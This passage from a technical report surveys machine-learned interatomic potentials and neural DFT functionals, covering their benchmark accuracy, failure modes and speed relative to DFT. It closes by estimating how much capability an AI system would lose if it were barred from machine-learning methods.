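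Accuracy is much worse for gases in unfamiliar metal-organic frameworks, porous crystals that could capture carbon dioxide from air. The UMA models' errors there are about 290 to 300 meV, roughly three times the target Wood and colleagues set for practical use.

Real problems often mix kinds of material, but databases for molecules and metals are usually computed with different functionals. Kim, You and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Cross-Domain Transfer for Universal Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials*, built SevenNet-Omni to handle such mixtures and trained it on 242 million structures from 15 databases. Most of its weights are shared across the databases, and a small set of extra weights adjusts the result to each version of DFT. They also recalculated about 0.1% of the structures in six of the databases with the DFT settings used for crystals, to give the network direct examples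 of how the versions differ.

SevenNet-Omni's average error was about 60 meV, or 1.4 kcal/mol, for hydrogen, oxygen, hydroxyl and carbon monoxide on five metals. Kim and colleagues report that it outperformed the other leading potentials on this test. They ran the comparison themselves, but they strengthened the baseline by trying each of the others with several of its DFT settings and showing the best result.

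### The ranking for crystals

Matbench Discovery is a public ranking of potentials for crystals. Riebesell, Goodall and colleagues (2025), who introduced it, treat the potentials as filters that pick out promising crystals from a large pool before anyone runs DFT on them. The ranking mainly tests how well the potentials predict whether a crystal is stable, meaning that its energy is lower than that of any competing crystal or mixture of crystals with the same overall composition. The stability threshold comes from DFT (Matbench Discovery, *Crystal Stability Prediction Metrics*), so the score does not show whether a laboratory could make the crystal.

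The main score, F1, combines precision P, the share of crystals labelled stable that are stable, with recall R, the share of stable crystals that the model finds:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

In late November 2026, the leading model, DPA-4.1-Max-OAM-PFT, had an F1 of 0.935. Its published scores imply that about 153 of every 1,000 candidates are stable by DFT. The model labels about 154 as stable, about 144 of them correctly. Its mistakes would tend to involve crystals near the threshold, because an average error of 17 meV per atom rarely matters for a crystal 100 meV per atom below the threshold but can easily change the label of one 5 meV below.

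The ranking also scores thermal conductivity, which measures how well heat flows through a crystal. Atoms in a solid carry heat as vibrations, so the result depends on how quickly the force changes as an atom moves, not just on the energy. The error is the difference between the predicted and DFT conductivities divided by their average, so 0 is perfect and 2 is the worst possible. A score of 0.08 means the conductivity is off by about 8%.

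| Model | Added to the ranking | F1 for stability | Energy error (meV per atom) | Thermal conductivity error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M3GNet | September 2022 | 0.569 | 75 | 1.409 |
| MACE-MP-0 | July 2023 | 0.669 | 57 | 0.682 |
| eqV2 M | October 2024 | 0.917 | 20 | 1.771 |
| eSEN-30M-OAM | March 2025 | 0.925 | 18 | 0.170 |
| DPA-4.1-Max-OAM-PFT | October 2026 | 0.935 | 17 | 0.081 |

Stability predictions have barely improved since early 2025, while the error in predicted thermal conductivity has halved. Wood and colleagues' UMA-M-1.1 reached an F1 of 0.929, but their small and large models performed so similarly that they do not expect further scaling to help on this benchmark.

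The top rankings change quickly. EPFL's *A New Reference Model for Machine-Learning–Driven Materials Discovery* (2026) reported in February that PET-OAM-XL ranked first, but by November it was eighth. The February and November leaders differ by only 0.011 in F1, so a user choosing a potential should probably care more about its other properties.

The combined score that determines the ranking weights stability at 50%, thermal conductivity at 40% and the accuracy of relaxed structures at 10%. It leaves out long simulations, which are a harder test and which the site scores separately. *ILMlip* (2026) used one of its potentials to simulate solids and liquids side by side and estimate the melting points of seven metals and salts. The average error was 58 K, which is within the range of other general-purpose potentials.

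### Where potentials fail

A machine-learned potential with a low average error can still have failures that appear only when researchers use it to run a simulation. Some of the best-known failures have become much smaller since 2024.

In a simulation of an isolated system, the total energy should stay constant. It does if the forces are the slope of an energy, because an atom that moves around a loop and returns to its starting point then gains no energy. Some networks save computation by predicting the forces as a separate output. These forces need not be the slope of any energy, so the total energy can drift. If each step added 0.0001 meV per atom, every atom would gain 100 meV after a million steps, or about a nanosecond, which is enough to heat a typical solid by almost 400 K.

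Direct prediction also explains eqV2 M's odd results in the table above. It classified crystals almost as well as the newest models, but its thermal conductivity error was close to the worst possible value. *EquiformerV3* (2026) reports an error of 0.275 for its network, compared with 1.676 for its direct-force predecessor, EquiformerV2, trained on the same data. The new network differs in other ways too, but every direct-force model in the November ranking scores around 1.7. Most developers now train a network to predict forces directly at first, which is faster, and then switch to computing them from the slope of the energy. The small and medium UMA models are trained this way and pass Wood and colleagues' test for energy conservation in both molecules and materials, although the test is pass-or-fail and does not measure the rate of drift.

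Early general-purpose potentials learned mostly from crystals close to their lowest-energy arrangement. They tended to underestimate forces further from that arrangement, so their energy surfaces were too soft and atoms in a hot simulation could move too easily. Training on strongly distorted structures helps. The thermal conductivity error of the network eSEN-30M fell from 0.34 when trained only on the older crystal data to 0.17 after training that included OMat24, a database with many high-energy structures. The same change cut EquiformerV3's error from 0.275 to 0.118. The larger training set also has about 70 times as many structures, so distortion may not be the only cause of the improvement.

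Another remedy is to train on the stiffness of the energy surface. Adding DFT data on crystal vibrations to the training of Nequix, a small network, reduced its thermal conductivity error from 0.446 to 0.307 while its F1 stayed at 0.75. Accurate energies do not guarantee accurate stiffness. *ILMlip* similarly finds that small networks lose the most accuracy on properties that depend on how quickly the forces change.

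Potentials can also be too stiff. Kim and colleagues found that most potentials trained only on crystals overestimate the energy of isolated molecules. When they simulated carbon dioxide approaching a metal-organic framework, this error made the molecule bind too strongly and the energy rise too steeply on either side of its equilibrium position. Correcting the isolated molecule's energy would not fix the problem, because the error varies with the molecule's position. Training on molecules as well as crystals greatly reduced the error.

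**Long-range forces.** Two opposite charges, each the size of an electron's, attract each other with an energy of about 2.1 eV, or 47 kcal/mol, when they are 7 Å apart in a vacuum. A network that links only atoms within 6 Å of each other cannot calculate this attraction if no other atoms lie between the charges. Wood and colleagues note that if a molecule starts 7 Å from a catalyst's surface, their model treats it as if the surface were not there.

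Levine and colleagues tested machine-learned potentials against density functional theory by pulling groups of molecules apart. The small model UMA-S-1.1 had an energy error of 0.47 kcal/mol at separations below about 6 Å and 4.49 kcal/mol beyond that. Its successor, UMA-S-1.2, reduced the long-range error to 0.74 kcal/mol, but the medium model's error is still 3.18 kcal/mol. Linking more distant atoms is not enough by itself, since a different network, GemNet-OC, had an error of 1.86 kcal/mol with a 6 Å limit and 1.78 kcal/mol with a 12 Å limit. The energy predicted by some models can also jump as molecules cross the limit, which Levine and colleagues call a serious issue.

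The height of a reaction barrier depends on a short-lived arrangement in which bonds are partly broken, and training data contain few structures like it. The UMA models' force errors on held-out reactions are about six times those on molecules with new formulas. Levine and colleagues list tests of barrier heights as future work. Kim and colleagues found errors well below 1 kcal/mol on the barriers to rotating one part of a molecule around a bond, which is an easier problem because no bond breaks.

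For reaction barriers, errors in the DFT training data may matter more than a potential's errors in reproducing that data. The revPBE functional has an average barrier error of 7.84 kcal/mol, which would make a reaction rate wrong by a factor of more than 500,000 at room temperature. PBE and related functionals supplied most of the training data for crystals and metal surfaces, so a potential that reproduced such data perfectly would make similar errors. The OMol25 dataset largely avoids this problem for molecules because its functional has an average barrier error of 1.33 kcal/mol.

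### Learning the missing term in DFT

Deep learning can also improve DFT itself, by supplying a better approximation to the exchange-correlation energy. Luise and colleagues at Microsoft Research did this with a functional called Skala. A program that uses it still runs the self-consistent loop, but in each cycle a neural network calculates

E_xc = −¾ (6/π)^(1/3) ∫ (ρ↑^(4/3) + ρ↓^(4/3)) f dr,

where ρ↑ and ρ↓ are the densities of electrons with the two possible spins. With f equal to 1, this is the textbook formula for exchange in a gas of electrons spread evenly through space. In Skala, f varies from point to point, and the network computes it from the same local information that semilocal functionals use. The network also passes information between points around each atom, which lets it take account of distant parts of the density without the expensive step in hybrid functionals. When Luise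 and colleagues removed this exchange of information, the average error about doubled.

Skala is a small network with 385,217 weights. Its accuracy comes largely from its training data, about 400,000 energy differences computed with quantum methods that are normally within 1 kcal/mol of experiment but far too slow for everyday use. Because these data are more accurate than DFT, Skala can be more accurate than other functionals.

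Skala's weighted average error on GMTKN55 was 2.80 kcal/mol, compared with 3.23 for ωB97M-V and 5.56 for B97M-V, the most accurate semilocal functional in the comparison. Luise and colleagues had removed from the training data every molecule with more than two atoms whose bond pattern matched that of a test molecule. Skala had the lowest error on 32 of the 55 sets. On the 76 reaction barriers, its error was 1.75 kcal/mol, higher than ωB97M-V's 1.33 but far lower than B97M-V's 4.15. Its average error on the energy needed to split small molecules into atoms was 1.23 kcal/mol, close to chemical accuracy.

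Skala improves on the best hybrid functional by only about 13%, but on functionals that need a similar amount of computation by about 50%. Its main advantage is therefore reaching the accuracy of a hybrid with less computation. It still relies on an older formula for the weak attraction between distant molecules, and its calculations are slightly less smooth than those of traditional functionals.

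DeepMind's DM21, an earlier attempt published in 2021, had an error of 3.97 on GMTKN55, and Abdallah and colleagues say that heavy computation, numerical instability and poor performance on unfamiliar systems limited its use. Skala seems easier to adopt. *Molecular Implementation of the Machine-Learned Skala Exchange-Correlation Functional in CP2K through GauXC* (Pöschel, Pototschnig and colleagues, 2026) describes building it into CP2K, a widely used simulation program, and reports an average error of 1.255 kcal/mol, against 1.243 in the reference results. *Native implementation of the machine-learned Skala exchange-correlation functional in CP2K* (2026) extends this work from molecules to condensed matter, which includes solids and liquids.

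Abdallah and colleagues fitted a family of functionals called CIDER by Gaussian process regression, which is machine learning but not deep learning. The method predicts a value for a new input from the input's similarity to known examples. The version for chemistry, CIDER26C, matches the accuracy of ωB97M-V on GMTKN55, but GMTKN55 was part of its training data. On 3,044 reactions outside that data, it was about as accurate as B3LYP and two other common hybrids.

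Abdallah and colleagues added computationally demanding calculations for metals to the training data for CIDER26SS, their version for surfaces. Standard semilocal functionals are known to misplace a carbon monoxide molecule on platinum. They put it in the hollow between several atoms, whereas experiments show that it sits directly above a single atom. CIDER26SS predicts the correct position, even when the researchers exclude all data on platinum metal and its surfaces from training. A method without neural networks can therefore gain a good deal from better data and carefully chosen physical inputs.

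Better functionals could produce better training data for potentials, and a potential may not need much of it. Only 0.5% of SevenNet-Omni's training data came from r²SCAN, a semilocal functional more accurate than PBE, yet Kim and colleagues report that the potential reproduces r²SCAN's energies well.

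## The speed of machine-learned potentials

A common claim is that machine-learned potentials are 10,000 times faster than density functional theory (DFT). Berkeley Lab's *Computational Chemistry Unlocked* (2025), the announcement of the OMol25 dataset, gives this figure but doesn't specify the molecule, the functional or the hardware used for either method.

### Tracing the 10,000-fold figure

One way to check the claim is to compare the computing time used to build OMol25 with the speed of a machine-learned potential. According to Levine and colleagues, the dataset's 140 million DFT calculations took 6.6 billion core-hours on ordinary processors, or about 47 core-hours for a typical structure of 50 atoms. Wood and colleagues report that their small model, UMA-S, evaluates a system of 1,000 atoms 16 times a second on an Nvidia H100, a data-centre graphics processor (GPU).

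Price is a reasonable basis for comparing processor cores with GPUs. The Dutch national supercomputer charges about as much for 192 cores as for one H100, according to *Benchmarking Chemically Scalable Machine-Learning Interatomic Potentials for Large-Scale Simulations of Multicomponent Alloys* (2026). At that rate, 47 core-hours cost as much as 880 seconds on an H100. UMA-S needs at most a sixteenth of a second for 50 atoms, so it is at least 14,000 times cheaper. Evaluating 20 such molecules at once raises the ratio to about 280,000. The claim is therefore plausible, even modest, for molecules of this size and the expensive hybrid functional used for OMol25.

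Husistein and Reiher (2026), in *A New Paradigm for Computational Chemistry*, found much smaller speedups on a single desktop computer. They timed the steps needed to relax naphthalene, an 18-atom molecule. DFT with the hybrid functional PBE0 took 29.3 seconds per step on four processor cores. Nine neural potentials took between 29 and 471 milliseconds on the same cores, making them 60 to 1,000 times faster. On a consumer graphics card, they were 380 to 3,200 times faster.

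The two results differ partly because the DFT calculations differ. Husistein and Reiher used a small basis set, the set of mathematical functions used to describe the electrons, while OMol25 used a much larger one. If DFT's computing time grows with the cube of the number of atoms, Husistein and Reiher's settings would need about 0.7 core-hours for 50 atoms, roughly a seventieth of the OMol25 average. The choice of DFT settings, program and processor can therefore change the speed ratio between DFT and the same machine-learned potential 70-fold.

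Rules of thumb vary just as widely. *A practical guide to machine learning interatomic potentials* (Jacobs, Morgan and colleagues, 2025) estimates that general-purpose potentials could screen materials roughly 1,000 times faster, even for modest cells. It also gives typical single-core times of 1,000 seconds per atom per step for DFT and 0.001 seconds for a neural potential, a ratio of a million.

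### Why the ratio depends on size

DFT's computing time grows roughly as the cube of the number of atoms n, because the program has to solve for all the electrons together. A potential's time grows in proportion to n, because each atom exchanges information only with neighbours inside a fixed cutoff. The ratio is therefore

t_DFT / t_potential = a n³ / (b n) = (a/b) n²,

where a and b depend on the programs, settings and hardware. Ten times as many atoms make the ratio 100 times larger.

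In the naphthalene test, the newer version of UMA-S, running on the graphics card, was about 960 times faster than DFT. By this formula it would be 10,000 times faster at about 58 atoms and 100,000 times faster at about 180. The slowest combination in the test was only 62 times faster than DFT and would reach 10,000 at about 230 atoms. Every potential becomes 10,000 times faster than DFT at some system size, so that figure means little without the size.

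The formula is only approximate for small systems. A GPU spends a fixed minimum time on each step, so adding atoms to a small system barely increases the potential's run time. Reschützegger, Aykent and colleagues (2026), in *Equivariant Interatomic Potentials without Tensor Products*, found that the run time of the potentials they tested became proportional to the number of atoms only above about 500. The run time of DFT on a small molecule may also grow more slowly than the cube of the system size.

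### Measured speeds

A potential's speed is usually measured in atom-steps per second, the number of atoms multiplied by the number of simulation steps the computer completes each second. At one million atom-steps per second, a simulation of 10,000 atoms advances 100 steps every second. With steps of one femtosecond, simulating a nanosecond of motion takes 10,000 seconds, or a little under three hours.

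The table combines measurements on Nvidia's H20 from *Universal Machine-learning Molecular Dynamics at the Speed of Empirical Potentials* (Li, Xue and colleagues, 2026) with measurements on the more powerful B200 from *ILMlip*. The errors are for crystals in the OMat24 database.

| Potential | GPU | Atom-steps per second | Energy error (meV per atom) |
|---|---|---|---|
| EquiformerV3 | H20 | 430 | 10.4 |
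| DPA4-Pro | H20 | 1,360 | 9.4 |
| MACE-OMAT-0, medium | H20 | 11,500 | 16.3 |
| ILMlip XXL | B200 | 510,000 | 11.6 |
| DPA4C-Plus | H20 | 2.2 million | 17.0 |
| DPA4C-Air | H20 | 3.8 million | 19.3 |
| NEP89 | H20 | 8.6 million | 85.5 |
| ILMlip XS | B200 | 12 million | 26.9 |
| DPA4C-Nano | H20 | 16.5 million | 33.0 |

The fastest neural potential here is 38,000 times faster than the slowest, a larger factor than the 10,000-fold speedup claimed over DFT. Most of the better-known general-purpose models are near the slow end. UMA-S runs at about 16,000 atom-steps per second on an H100. *Orb-v3* (Rhodes, Vandenhaute and colleagues, 2025) timed models on 1,000 atoms with an H200 and reports 3,500 atom-steps per second for SevenNet-MF-ompa, 28,100 for the most accurate version of the paper's own Orb-v3, and 216,500 for a version that predicts forces directly and considers at most 20 neighbours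 per atom. *Wisevolve Potential Engine* (2026) claims the highest speed, 100 million atom-steps per second on a single GPU.

DPA4C is fast because it does very little computation for each pair of atoms. Its learned functions depend only on the distance between two atoms and on their elements, so the program can compute them in advance and look them up in a table during the simulation. It passes messages only once and never stores them in the GPU's main memory. The smaller versions of ILMlip reduce the number of pairs by giving each element its own cutoff of between 4 and 6 Å. A copper atom then has 18 neighbours, compared with 78 under a uniform 6 Å cutoff.

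The faster models are somewhat less accurate in general and much less accurate on molecules. When Li and colleagues trained DPA4C on OMol25, the largest version had an average energy error of 16.8 kcal/mol and the smallest 41.0, compared with 1.8 for a small version of eSEN, a slower network. The fast models can be used for many crystals and alloys, but chemists who need accurate reaction energies still have to use slower ones.

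Software affects speed as much as the network does. NEP89 ran at 8.6 million atom-steps per second on the H20 in its own simulation program, but at only 2.2 million on the B200 through ASE, a general-purpose toolkit. The tests also used different crystals, diamond in one and copper in the other. With the small ILMlip S and 100,000 atoms, a step took 5.5 milliseconds. Adding one of ASE's standard thermostats, which hold the temperature constant, raised this to 16 to 22 milliseconds, so the thermostat took longer than the neural network.

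Adding GPUs helps with large systems much more than with long simulations, because each step can't start until the one before it finishes. Li and colleagues simulated two billion atoms on 1,024 older GPUs at 83% to 91% of the ideal speed. With two million atoms on the same GPUs, they reached only 7% to 16% of the ideal speed, and the fastest version simulated 37 nanoseconds a day.

### Paying for the training data

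The break-even formula for solvers of fluid equations also shows when a potential repays the DFT calculations in its training data. When a potential is thousands of times faster than DFT, the number of DFT calculations it must replace is very nearly

N = M + C_train / t,

where M is the number of DFT calculations in the training data, t is the cost of one of them, and C_train is the cost of training the network. With 100 million training calculations, the potential has to replace about 100 million others. A simulation needs one calculation per step, so at one femtosecond per step this comes to 100 nanoseconds, added up over everyone who uses the potential. For OMol25 it is 140 nanoseconds.

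Training the network barely changes the break-even. *ILMlip* cites more than 20,000 H100 hours for PET-OAM-XL, one of the most compute-intensive potentials to train. Counting each GPU as 192 cores, that is about 3.8 million core-hours, roughly the compute needed for 81,000 OMol25-type calculations. It would lengthen the break-even by less than 0.1 nanoseconds.

The estimate assumes that the DFT calculations a potential replaces take as much computing time as those in its training data. By the cubic rule, a DFT step for 500 atoms takes 1,000 times as much computing time as one for 50, so after 0.14 nanoseconds a simulation of 500 atoms would have saved as much as OMol25 took to produce. If a chemist needed only the faster settings of the naphthalene test, the potential would save about a seventieth as much per step, and the original break-even point would rise to around 9 microseconds. The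 estimate also assumes that the potential needs no further DFT data and that people would otherwise have run the DFT calculations. Nobody would simulate microseconds with a hybrid functional, so for long simulations the potential makes new work possible rather than strictly saving computing time.

For a researcher who studies one material, a potential can start saving computing time much sooner. *ILMlip* describes fine-tuning a small pretrained model to each of six materials, using about 2,000 DFT snapshots per material and 3 to 16 minutes of training on one GPU. If each snapshot took one DFT calculation, the potential would make up for those calculations after 2,000 simulation steps. The same network trained from scratch on those snapshots had nearly the same average force error (33.3 against 33.5 meV/Å), so the large pretraining dataset was not needed for accuracy on these materials. The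 fine-tuned model simulated 3 nanoseconds, or six million steps, in 3.7 hours on cells of up to 512 atoms. At 29 seconds per step, DFT would take more than five years to run as many steps for naphthalene alone.

### Rivals without neural networks

DFT is a slow baseline, since several methods besides machine-learned potentials are also faster. Jacobs and colleagues collected typical speeds on a single processor core, rounded to about the nearest power of ten.

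| Method | How it gets the energy | Seconds per atom per step | Speed relative to DFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| DFT, about 100 atoms | Solves for the electrons | 1,000 | 1 |
| GAP | Gaussian process fitted to DFT | 0.002 | 500,000 |
| DeepMD, M3GNet | Neural network fitted to DFT | 0.001 | 1 million |
| ReaxFF | Complex empirical force field | 0.001 | 1 million |
| ACE, MTP | Fixed descriptors, typically with a linear fit to DFT | 0.0001 | 10 million |
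| Ultra-fast potentials | Simple curves, linear fit to DFT | 0.000001 | 1 billion |
| EAM | Simple empirical force field | 0.000001 | 1 billion |

Every method below DFT in the table is at least 500,000 times faster than DFT, and the neural networks are among the slower ones. Most of the gain therefore comes from not solving for the electrons, which does not require deep learning. The networks' remaining advantage depends on whether a method without deep learning is also accurate enough.

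**Empirical force fields** are short formulas with a few constants fitted to data, and they can be extremely fast. In the naphthalene test, a general-purpose force field took 0.15 milliseconds per step on the same four cores, 190 to 3,100 times less than the neural potentials. However, Jacobs and colleagues note that the errors of machine-learned potentials are often ten times smaller than those of typical force fields, so the comparison is not between equally accurate methods. The smallest networks are now as fast as some force fields. On one GPU, DPA4C-Nano ran 1.8 times as fast as MEAM, a force field for metals and similar materials, in diamond and 2.5 times as fast in copper. It was still 30 times slower than the Tersoff force field in diamond and 7 times slower than EAM in copper.

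**Semi-empirical quantum methods.** GFN2-xTB still solves for the electrons, but only the outer ones, and it replaces the slowest parts of the calculation with fitted formulas. As a rule of thumb, such methods run hundreds to thousands of times faster than hybrid DFT on small molecules. If GFN2-xTB took a thousandth of DFT's time on naphthalene, it would need 29 milliseconds per step, the same as the fastest neural potential on the same cores. But it is less accurate than a good functional. Levine and colleagues used an xTB method to prepare the starting structures of metal complexes for OMol25, then calculated the energies with DFT. GFN2-xTB's running time also grows faster than the number of atoms, so neural potentials become faster on larger systems.

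Linear-scaling DFT programs ignore the links between distant electrons, which hardly affect each other. Their running time then grows in proportion to the number of atoms, as a potential's does, and they are nearly as accurate as ordinary DFT. The extra computation this requires makes them worthwhile only for large systems, and they work less well for metals, in which electrons influence each other over longer distances. Suppose such a program overtakes ordinary DFT at 1,000 atoms. A potential that is 14,000 times faster than DFT at 50 atoms would be 5.6 million times faster at 1,000 atoms, and the ratio would then stop growing. At ordinary system sizes, linear-scaling DFT doesn't reduce the potentials' 10,000-fold speed advantage.

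Potentials fitted by regression are the strongest rivals to neural networks, because researchers fit them to the same DFT data and they are nearly as accurate for a single material. ACE describes the surroundings of each atom with a fixed set of mathematical functions, and in its simplest form finds their coefficients by linear regression. In a test on copper-aluminium alloys that Jacobs and colleagues cite, ACE took 0.06 to 0.18 milliseconds per atom per step on one processor core. MACE, a neural network, took 0.04 to 0.12 milliseconds on a data-centre GPU. GAP, the Gaussian-process method, took 2.1 milliseconds on one core.

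On equal hardware, either neural networks or regression can be faster. *Overcoming speed-accuracy trade-offs with medium-sized interatomic potentials* (2026) gives times for an alloy of 500,000 atoms on an H100. SNAP, another linear potential, took 0.073 microseconds per atom per step, and a small GRACE network that passes messages between atoms took 12.9, almost 180 times as long. But small networks built for speed can be faster than regression. In *General-Purpose Machine-Learned Potential for CrCoNi Alloys Enabling Large-Scale Atomistic Simulations* (2026), a neural potential ran about five times as fast as MTP on the same processor. Although these comparisons do not match the methods' accuracy exactly, they indicate that little of the 10,000-fold ratio remains when networks are compared with regression for a single material, and that regression is often faster.

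Jacobs and colleagues find that deep learning usually gives the highest accuracy when speed is no constraint. A general-purpose deep learning network also has the advantage of covering most of the periodic table after one round of training. A regression potential normally covers a few elements, and Li and colleagues estimate that generating data for each new system takes weeks to months.

### A result that needed the speed

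Searching for new crystals requires speed and breadth. According to Jacobs and colleagues, Merchant and colleagues used GNoME, a graph neural network from Google DeepMind, to propose 381,000 new crystals that should be stable at absolute zero. This increased the number of inorganic materials predicted to be stable nearly tenfold. GNoME estimated each crystal's formation energy directly, without simulating how its atoms move.

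Such a search has to assess far more candidates than it keeps. At the typical speeds in the table, a single DFT step for each of a million candidates with 100 atoms would take about 28 million core-hours, while a neural potential would take about 28 core-hours. Smaller crystals would need fewer core-hours with either method. A linear potential would be faster still, but researchers would have to fit a new one for nearly every combination of elements.

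## What a system without machine-learning knowledge would give up

A restricted system's loss on a task is its forgone capability: the best result that all known methods can achieve minus the best result that its permitted methods can achieve. For a fixed budget of time and computing power,

F = Q(best of all methods) − Q(best of the permitted methods),

where Q is a score that rises with quality, such as GDT_TS for protein structures.

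Forgone capability can differ from the performance gap. It is never negative, because a system with access to every method could still use the permitted ones. In station tests, for example, ECMWF's physics-based ensemble predicted wind better than its neural ensemble, so a system limited to physics would give up nothing on that task. Forgone capability can also exceed the gap if the best method combines deep learning with physics. The top-ranked group for RNA in CASP16 used a physics-based program together with AlphaFold 3. Deep learning alone had no lead over traditional methods on those targets, but a system without AlphaFold 3 would still lose whatever the combination added.

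### Three versions of the restriction

"Without machine-learning knowledge" can mean at least three things, and the forgone capability depends heavily on which one the developers choose.

- A training ban withholds only the skill of designing and training neural networks. The system may still run networks that people have finished.
- A network ban removes neural networks altogether, including finished ones.
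- A fitting ban removes all statistical fitting, from linear regression to the tuned constants in a weather model.

The bans are listed from least to most strict, so the capability lost stays the same or grows with each one. The table shows the best methods that would remain.

| Task | Training ban | Network ban | Fitting ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protein structure | AlphaFold 2 (GDT_TS of at least 84.6) | Robetta (44.7) | At best UNRES (29.2), whose force field also contains fitted constants |
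| Drug binding | AlphaFold 3, Boltz-2 | Docking, free-energy perturbation | No practical method |
| Weather | AIFS, WeatherNext 2 | ENS with statistical correction (EMOS) | The basic equations, without tuned formulas or data assimilation |
| Atomic simulation | UMA and other neural potentials | DFT, regression potentials such as ACE | DFT with a functional such as PBE |

A system banned from training networks would lose nothing at first on a task for which people have already built a good network. But the ban would rule out work like *AgentFold* (2026), in which AI agents started from the code of ESMFold, a protein-folding network, and proposed, wrote and tested about 80 modified versions, using some 5,000 GPU hours.

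A training ban becomes a greater handicap as the already trained networks age. *Evaluation of ECMWF forecasts* (Haiden, Janousek and colleagues, 2025) reports that the lead of AI weather models over physics-based ones tends to shrink unless developers retrain the networks on more recent data. At the time of that report, ECMWF's physics-based forecast was already slightly more skilful than Huawei's Pangu-Weather in the upper air. A system under a training ban could not retrain the networks itself or adapt a neural potential to a new alloy, although it could still fit a regression potential.

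A ban on neural networks would lower accuracy in protein structure prediction by at least 40 GDT_TS points, and the remaining method usually fails to find the right fold. Drug design would lose less. *AgenticPosesRanker* (2026) cites a test of ten docking programs on more than 2,000 complexes, where the programs reproduced roughly 60% to 80% of the measured poses. The correlation between their scores and measured binding strength was seldom above 0.60. However, such tests usually supply the protein's measured structure, which a system without AlphaFold would have to wait for a laboratory to provide.

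In weather forecasting, a ban on neural networks would still leave a strong physics-based model, ENS, and the regression methods that correct it. The neural network WeatherNext 2 had about 13% lower error than the corrected ENS on temperature three days ahead. Fitting also matters inside physics-based models. *Can LLM Agents Improve Imperfect Earth System Model Parameterizations?* (Lamb, 2026) compared neural networks with four classical formulas for how cloud droplets merge into rain. The networks often outperformed the published formulas, but their lead narrowed or disappeared once Lamb refitted the formulas' constants to the same simulations.

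A ban on fitting parameters to data would do far more damage. It would remove co-evolution analysis, the energy terms that Rosetta derives by counting features of known protein structures, and the scoring functions of most docking programs. In DFT, it would rule out B3LYP, which has three fitted parameters, and ωB97M-V, which has 12. It would still allow PBE, whose constants come from theory, but a close relative of PBE makes errors about six times as large as ωB97M-V's on reaction barriers.

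Weather forecasting would lose data assimilation, its method for estimating the initial state of the atmosphere. *The quiet revolution of numerical weather prediction* (Bauer, Thorpe and Brunet, 2015) describes data assimilation as a Bayesian inversion problem, in which the most probable state of the atmosphere is inferred from uncertain evidence. This is statistical fitting on an enormous scale. Without it, a system would have to go back to interpolating between instruments.

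A literal ban on fitting would forbid even averaging. The constant c that minimises Σ(xᵢ − c)² is the average of the measurements xᵢ, so a chemist who averages ten readings of a melting point has fitted a model with one parameter. No experimental scientist can work under such a rule. Limiting the number of parameters instead would not separate neural networks from other methods. Skala, the neural functional for DFT, has far fewer fitted parameters than a co-evolution model of a 100-residue protein, which has no layers.

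### Years of progress and doublings of computing power

A 10% lower forecast error, 40 GDT_TS points and a 10,000-fold speedup are hard to compare directly. One way to put them on a common scale is to estimate how long the older methods would take to catch up, or how much more computing power they would need.

For weather, the conversion uses forecast days. A new model gains one day if its six-day forecast is as good as the old model's five-day forecast. Haiden and Chevallier equate AIFS's 10% improvement in rainfall forecasts with a gain of half a day to a day. Bauer and co-authors found that forecasts three to ten days ahead had been improving by about one day per decade. At that pace, AIFS's gain in rainfall equals 5 to 10 years of progress in physics-based forecasting.

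This estimate takes the historical pace of improvement in forecasts of the height of the 500 hPa pressure level and applies it to rainfall, which may have improved at a different rate. As a rough check, ECMWF's November 2024 upgrade improved its physics-based rainfall forecasts by 0.5% to 1%. A 10% gain would take about 10 to 20 upgrades of that size, or 5 to 20 years at one or two upgrades a year.

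The loss is smaller for the upper air. Haiden and colleagues estimate that AI models lead by about a third of a forecast day, or a little over three years at the historical pace of improvement. They note that ECMWF's physics-based model has a similar lead over those of other weather centres. By this measure, a system that couldn't use neural networks would trail the best AI forecasts by about as much as other weather centres trail ECMWF.

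The years are calendar years of forecast improvement from all sources, including faster computers and new satellites. An AI system that improved only the equations would have to close the gap without that help, but it might write and test code much faster than people do. The conversion to years therefore does not predict how long a restricted system would take.

In atomic simulation, DFT would need about 13 doublings of computing power to match a machine-learned potential that is 10,000 times faster, since log₂ 10,000 is 13.3. If the computing power that a given sum buys doubled every two years, this would take about 27 years. Because DFT's computing time grows with the cube of the number of atoms, 10,000 times more computing power would let it treat about 21.5 times as many atoms, or a little over 1,000 instead of 50.

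The 13 doublings apply only when both methods simulate the same small system. A potential's computing time grows in proportion to the number of atoms, so it can run a step on 500,000 atoms with the computing power DFT needs for a step on 50. A DFT step on 500,000 atoms would need 10¹² times as much computing power as one on 50, which is about 40 doublings.

Most of this loss comes from the ban on fitting, however. A system banned only from using neural networks could still use regression potentials, which in the alloy tests ranged from much faster than neural ones to about five times slower. It would therefore give up between zero and two or three doublings of speed, though the tests did not compare potentials at exactly equal accuracy.

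The ban on neural networks would reduce the range of materials a system could search, because a regression potential normally covers only a few elements. Choosing three elements from 80 gives 82,160 combinations. If each needed its own potential and 2,000 DFT calculations to fit it, searching all of them would take about 164 million calculations, slightly more than the number in the OMol25 dataset. That would be a very large but possible project. With four elements, the number rises to 3.2 billion.

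Neither conversion works well for protein structure. Converting a gap into years means dividing it by the older methods' rate of improvement, which was close to zero. UNRES gained half a point in the two years between CASP13 and CASP14. At that rate, closing a 40-point gap would take 160 years, which only shows that the method had almost stopped improving. GDT_TS points also differ in value, because those that separate a wrong fold from the right one matter more than those near 100.

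Extra computing power does not reliably improve accuracy either, because more runs of Rosetta cannot correct its energy function. Simulating the folding process atom by atom has the same weakness. If a graphics processor simulates a microsecond of motion a day, a protein that folds in 10 milliseconds needs 10,000 days. Doubling the processor's speed 13 times would cut this to a little over one day, but whether the simulated chain had the right shape would still depend on the force field. AlphaFold 2 avoided this problem by learning from measured structures, which provide information that extra computing power cannot.

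### Better classical methods

These estimates use the classical methods as people have developed them so far. A capable system without machine-learning knowledge might improve those methods and so give up less. AI agents have recently improved such methods in several fields.

The clearest case is the SAT solver, a program that decides whether some choice of true and false values can satisfy a long list of conditions. In *Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness* (2025), AI agents rewrote five solvers that people had entered in a 2024 competition, working over dozens of cycles with only that year's test problems as feedback. The resulting solvers outperformed the winners of the 2025 competition. A SAT solver searches by logical deduction and does not need to fit a model to data, so a system restricted by any of the three bans might still be able to make this kind of improvement.

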